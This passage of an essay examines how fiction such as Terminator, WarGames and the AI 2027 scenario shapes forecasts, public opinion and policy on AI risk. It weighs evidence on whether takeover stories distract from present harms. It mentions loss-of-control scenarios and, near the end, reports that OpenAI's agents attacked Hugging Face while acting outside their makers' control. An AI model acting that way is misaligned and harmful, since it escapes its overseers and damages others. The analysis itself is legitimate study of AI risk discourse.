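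One reader replied to Dai that the T-1000, the liquid-metal killer in *Terminator 2*, had given him an early idea of an agent that pursues a goal efficiently. He kept that idea but rejected the plot, since he said a real T-1000 would have won as soon as it had a clear view of its target, and Skynet could simply have sent a 100-megaton bomb. Another reader objected that in a sane world such ideas would come from serious analysis. They would, but in the 1950s and 1960s most people who came across the idea of a superhuman machine found it in a story.

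People can also use a story to rehearse a decision. *Learning from counterfactuals* says that its writer's reactions to imaginary catastrophes still inform what he does. Organizations rehearse decisions in exercises. A company that acts out a night on which it has to shut down its most profitable system may discover that nobody on duty has the authority to do it, which is a real gap in its plan even if the emergency is unlikely.

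### *AI 2027*

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) present a forecast as a story. It follows an invented company, OpenBrain, from unreliable AI agents to superintelligence, then splits into two endings: a "race" in which humans may lose control and a more hopeful "slowdown". They drew on trends, wargames and expert feedback. They wrote one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and started again.

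*AI 2027* says it aimed for accuracy with no particular ending in mind, so Yudkowsky's first premise applies to it only weakly, but the problem of presenting a single line of events remains. A note added in November 2025 explains that 2027 had been the modal forecast, the single most likely year, and that the median forecasts were somewhat later. Someone who gives 2027 a 20% chance, and every other year less, has 2027 as a mode but still thinks it will probably be another year, which the title can't convey. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) criticizes the scenario for asserting that superintelligence will "almost certainly" destroy humanity or make it obsolete within a decade, although the scenario's introduction calls it one of many possible futures. If a critic who examined the argument step by step thought the scenario was presented as nearly certain, casual readers probably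 did too.

Unlike a film, the scenario *AI 2027* contains numerical predictions for specific dates. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), by the AI Futures Project, which also wrote the scenario, compares those for 2025 with what happened.

| Prediction | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
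| Leading company's annualized revenue in 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Lead of the top US company over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The group judged that progress on the quantitative measures was about 65% of the predicted pace. Averaging all 15 predictions gives 75%, but seven of them concern computing power, and the group didn't want those to dominate. At 65%, the scenario's takeoff would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029. The group also expected computing power and staff to grow more slowly, which moved the range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

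Nine months later the group changed its mind. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because of AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that if METR was right, the acceleration due to AI was five months ahead of the scenario. All of them now expect that in 2027 there will be AI that a company would rather have than its entire human research staff. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of this below 50%, "but not so far under", and worries that some people are overreacting. Naam thinks reality is falling further behind the scenario, because between June and October the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's agents complete reliably grew much more slowly than the scenario predicts.

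The group deserves credit for publishing such a scorecard, though it graded its own work and chose the weights. It also admits that some of its successes were easy, including a passage on how companies train AI that was already true when the group published it. The scorecard measures how fast the world is moving along the scenario's path. The group also checks whether events are heading in a different direction, but a single figure for pace cannot show whether they are.

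When the early steps of a story come true, the whole story becomes more probable, but its last steps do not become more likely. An accurate revenue forecast, for example, is little help in judging whether machines will deceive their makers. If a story has five steps, each with an 80% chance of coming true, the whole story has a 33% chance. Once the first two steps have happened, that rises to 51%, but each remaining step still has an 80% chance.

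Kokotajlo's earlier record is a better reason to take him seriously. In August 2021, before ChatGPT, he published a scenario, "What 2026 Looks Like". *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on his co-author Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, says that he got nearly everything right. He expected American limits on chip exports to China in mid-2024 and an AI victory at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both came sooner, in late 2022. Alexander is hardly a neutral judge, and few people look up the scenarios from 2021 that failed.

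### "That's just science fiction"

The opposite error is to reject a claim because it resembles a story. H. G. Wells described atomic bombs in *The World Set Free* (1914). His aviators drop the bombs by hand, and the bombs go on exploding for years. A physicist in the 1930s would have been wrong to dismiss atomic weapons because they came from a novel, and also wrong to expect them to work as Wells described.

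An observation supports a claim only if it is more likely when the claim is true than when the claim is false. Film-makers would produce stories about machine takeovers in either case, because a takeover makes a good plot. Someone who gives a takeover a 10% chance and then learns that Hollywood has filmed it many times should therefore still give it about a 10% chance. A person who got the idea from *The Terminator* had a bad reason for believing it, but the claim should then be judged on other grounds, and its appearance in a film shouldn't count against it.

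A story may be used in an argument about AI only if its author knew something about the subject. *WarGames* (1983) is about a teenager who breaks into a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war. Its writers consulted Willis Ware of the RAND Corporation, who had warned about the security of computer networks since 1967. Ware's expertise gave viewers who knew about the consultation some reason to take the break-in seriously.

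The philosopher Huw Price (2024) argues more generally, in *Big bang, low bar*, that the worse a possible disaster is, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. He was objecting to a June 2023 editorial in *Nature* that told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" and contrasted "fearmongering narratives" with serious discussion. Price uses the example of the space shuttle *Challenger*, for which NASA's managers aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while engineers told the physicist Richard Feynman that the risk was more like 1 in 100. For a technology that might threaten the whole species, Price suggests a very crude upper limit of 1 in 10 million, roughly the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation.

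By that standard, "it sounds like a film" is not nearly enough reason to dismiss a warning. But the principle seems to let anyone demand attention by inventing a large enough catastrophe. Price answers that people have to rely on the expertise of whoever raises the alarm, and that the probabilities experts give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. His case therefore depends on those experts being roughly right about the size of the risk, and a frightening plot does not strengthen it.

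People can call an AI risk "sci-fi" without giving any argument that it is unreal. When the political scientist Emma Hoes announced a finding about public opinion, she contrasted current threats with "sci-fi doom". *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* quotes her and calls the phrase "totally inappropriate". Her finding didn't depend on the phrase, but readers who saw only the announcement might have thought she had shown the risk to be imaginary.

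### Presidents, generals and company heads

President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. In *Biden signing new AI order*, Boak and O'Brien (2023) reported for the Associated Press that he had watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* at Camp David. The Entity, the film's rogue AI, sinks a submarine in the opening minutes. Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff, watched the film with him and said that if Biden hadn't already been concerned, "he saw plenty more to worry about". Two days later, Fortune (2023) wrote that the Entity had "helped inspire" the order, a claim neither Reed nor the Associated Press had made.

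Boak and O'Brien describe many other influences on Biden's order. Biden had seen fake images of himself and his dog, and had heard software turn three seconds of a voice into an entire fake conversation. His cabinet and his science advisers had each discussed AI at two meetings. In June, before the film came out, he told civil society groups in San Francisco to take as long as they needed. Boak and O'Brien connect one part of the order, the labelling of AI-generated material, to his worries about fake images and sounds, but they don't connect any part of it to the film.

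The evidence that *WarGames* influenced policy is much stronger. According to the journalist Fred Kaplan's book *Dark Territory* (2016), President Reagan saw the film at Camp David in June 1983 and asked the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff whether such a break-in could really happen. The general came back a week later and told him that the problem was much worse than he thought. Reagan signed a directive on computer security in September 1984. This account still relies on people's memories, but it traces the steps from the film to the directive. The film prompted Reagan's question, and the general's staff answered it by examining real computers.

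The evidence that fiction influenced military AI is weaker. Bory, Natale and Katzenbach (2024), in *Strong and weak AI narratives*, cite work by Christoph Ernst on a 2013 change in American military policy, from machines that execute a mission to machines that perform one autonomously. Ernst connects the new language with films such as the *Terminator* and *Alien* sequels. The similar wording could reflect the films' influence, but engineers had long used "autonomy" for spacecraft and robots, and military planners have practical reasons to want weapons that keep working when an enemy jams the radio. A memo or an interview in which a planner mentioned the films would be stronger evidence.

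Vice President JD Vance reportedly read *AI 2027* (*AI 2027 vs. Reality*, 2026), but no one has traced any decision of his to it in the way that Kaplan traces Reagan's directive to *WarGames*.

Company heads have left clearer records of their tastes. Elon Musk's SpaceX named its landing platforms after ships in Banks's Culture novels, and his AI company said in 2023 that it had modelled its chatbot Grok on *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. In May 2024, Sam Altman posted the word "her" on the day OpenAI demonstrated a talking version of ChatGPT. Scarlett Johansson, the actress who voices Samantha in *Her*, said he had asked her to voice the product and she had refused. OpenAI said it had hired a different actress and had not meant to imitate Johansson. Fiction plainly influenced the names and the publicity, and perhaps the design.

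It is harder to show that fiction influenced the forecasts. In March 2024, Musk wrote that AI would "probably be smarter than any single human next year", and smarter than all humans combined by 2029. *2025 in AI predictions* grades the first claim "mostly false", but notes that AI's uneven abilities make it hard to judge. At Davos in January 2026, Musk moved the first date to the end of that year or the next, and the second to about 2030 or 2031. Kokotajlo and colleagues quote Altman as saying that OpenAI is aiming for "superintelligence in the true sense of the word". Both men have read the fiction, but they also sell AI to customers and investors, and that alone is reason to make big promises.

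### Do these stories distract from existing systems?

Bory and colleagues are concerned more with what such claims displace than with whether they are true. They contrast strong AI narratives, which may or may not be fiction, with weak ones, which are about systems that already exist. Their example is Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who decided in 2022 that the company's language model LaMDA was sentient and compared it to a seven- or eight-year-old who happens to know physics. Google denied that LaMDA was sentient and fired him, but newspapers debated whether the program had come to life.

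Bory and colleagues make a similar complaint about the Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023, which warned of "nonhuman minds" that might replace people. They concede that nobody can rule out such a future, but fear that concern about it will draw attention, and with it money and political effort, away from discrimination, fake images and the copyright of artists and writers. Some of the specialists interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* had the same worry.

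Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings about existential risk make people less concerned about the harms AI already causes. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants, 1,500 in Britain and the rest in the United States. One group read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that they would differ in content but not in tone.

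The headlines about catastrophe raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of its capability to cause immediate harm also rose, by 0.18 and 0.12, although the second increase was not significant after correction for the number of tests. In every group, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

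One result does fit the distraction theory. In the second experiment, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction, the p-value was 0.051, just above the usual threshold for significance. In the third experiment, which was larger, the rating was 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Hoes and Gilardi call the evidence on impact mixed and reasonably conclude that there is no consistent sign of distraction.

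This answers only part of the criticism. A participant can give every risk a high rating, but a parliament that spends a week on one subject has a week less for the others. The experiments also measured opinions after people had read a few headlines, not after years of watching films, and they did not study editors, legislators or funders.

The policies that Bory and colleagues examine provide some evidence about legislators, and it points mostly the other way. A draft report for the European Parliament compared AI to a fifth element, after air, earth, water and fire. Yet the European Union's AI Act of 2024 lists uses such as biometrics, education and border control as high-risk, and Bory and colleagues found no clear reference to strong AI in the Act's account of harms. The grand language in the preamble does not seem to have prevented ordinary regulation in the text. Biden's order likewise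 combined safety tests for the most advanced systems with provisions on privacy, civil rights and workers.

Campaigners have a different complaint, that stories of extinction don't work. In a November 2025 preprint from groups that want the public to engage with AI policy, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues argue that such stories have failed to mobilize people for long, and that messages about jobs, relationships and mental health raise more concern.

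The two kinds of story have also become harder to tell apart since Bory and colleagues wrote. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the event involved an existing system and a real company. But the agents also acted outside their makers' control, and in 2024 a story about that would have counted as a strong AI narrative.

Bory and colleagues want weak AI narratives at the centre of public debate. The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, had made broader recommendations in *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* (2018), a report produced with the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. The report found that popular English-language stories concentrated on humanlike machines and on extremes of hope and fear. It called for a wider range of stories, more contact between AI researchers and the people who write about AI, and public discussions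 in which people could say what they wanted from the technology.

More variety in stories would help with the problem of starting from *The Matrix*, since someone who knows twenty different stories is less likely to treat the question raised by one of them as the only one. It might also help people like the students in Budapest, who could describe a disastrous future much more easily than a good one. Fiction would still not be a representative sample of possible futures, because writers would choose what makes a good story, and everyday software, such as a program that assesses loan applications, rarely does. One exception is Steven Soderbergh's *Kimi* (2022), which Bory and colleagues mention and which is a thriller about a voice assistant.
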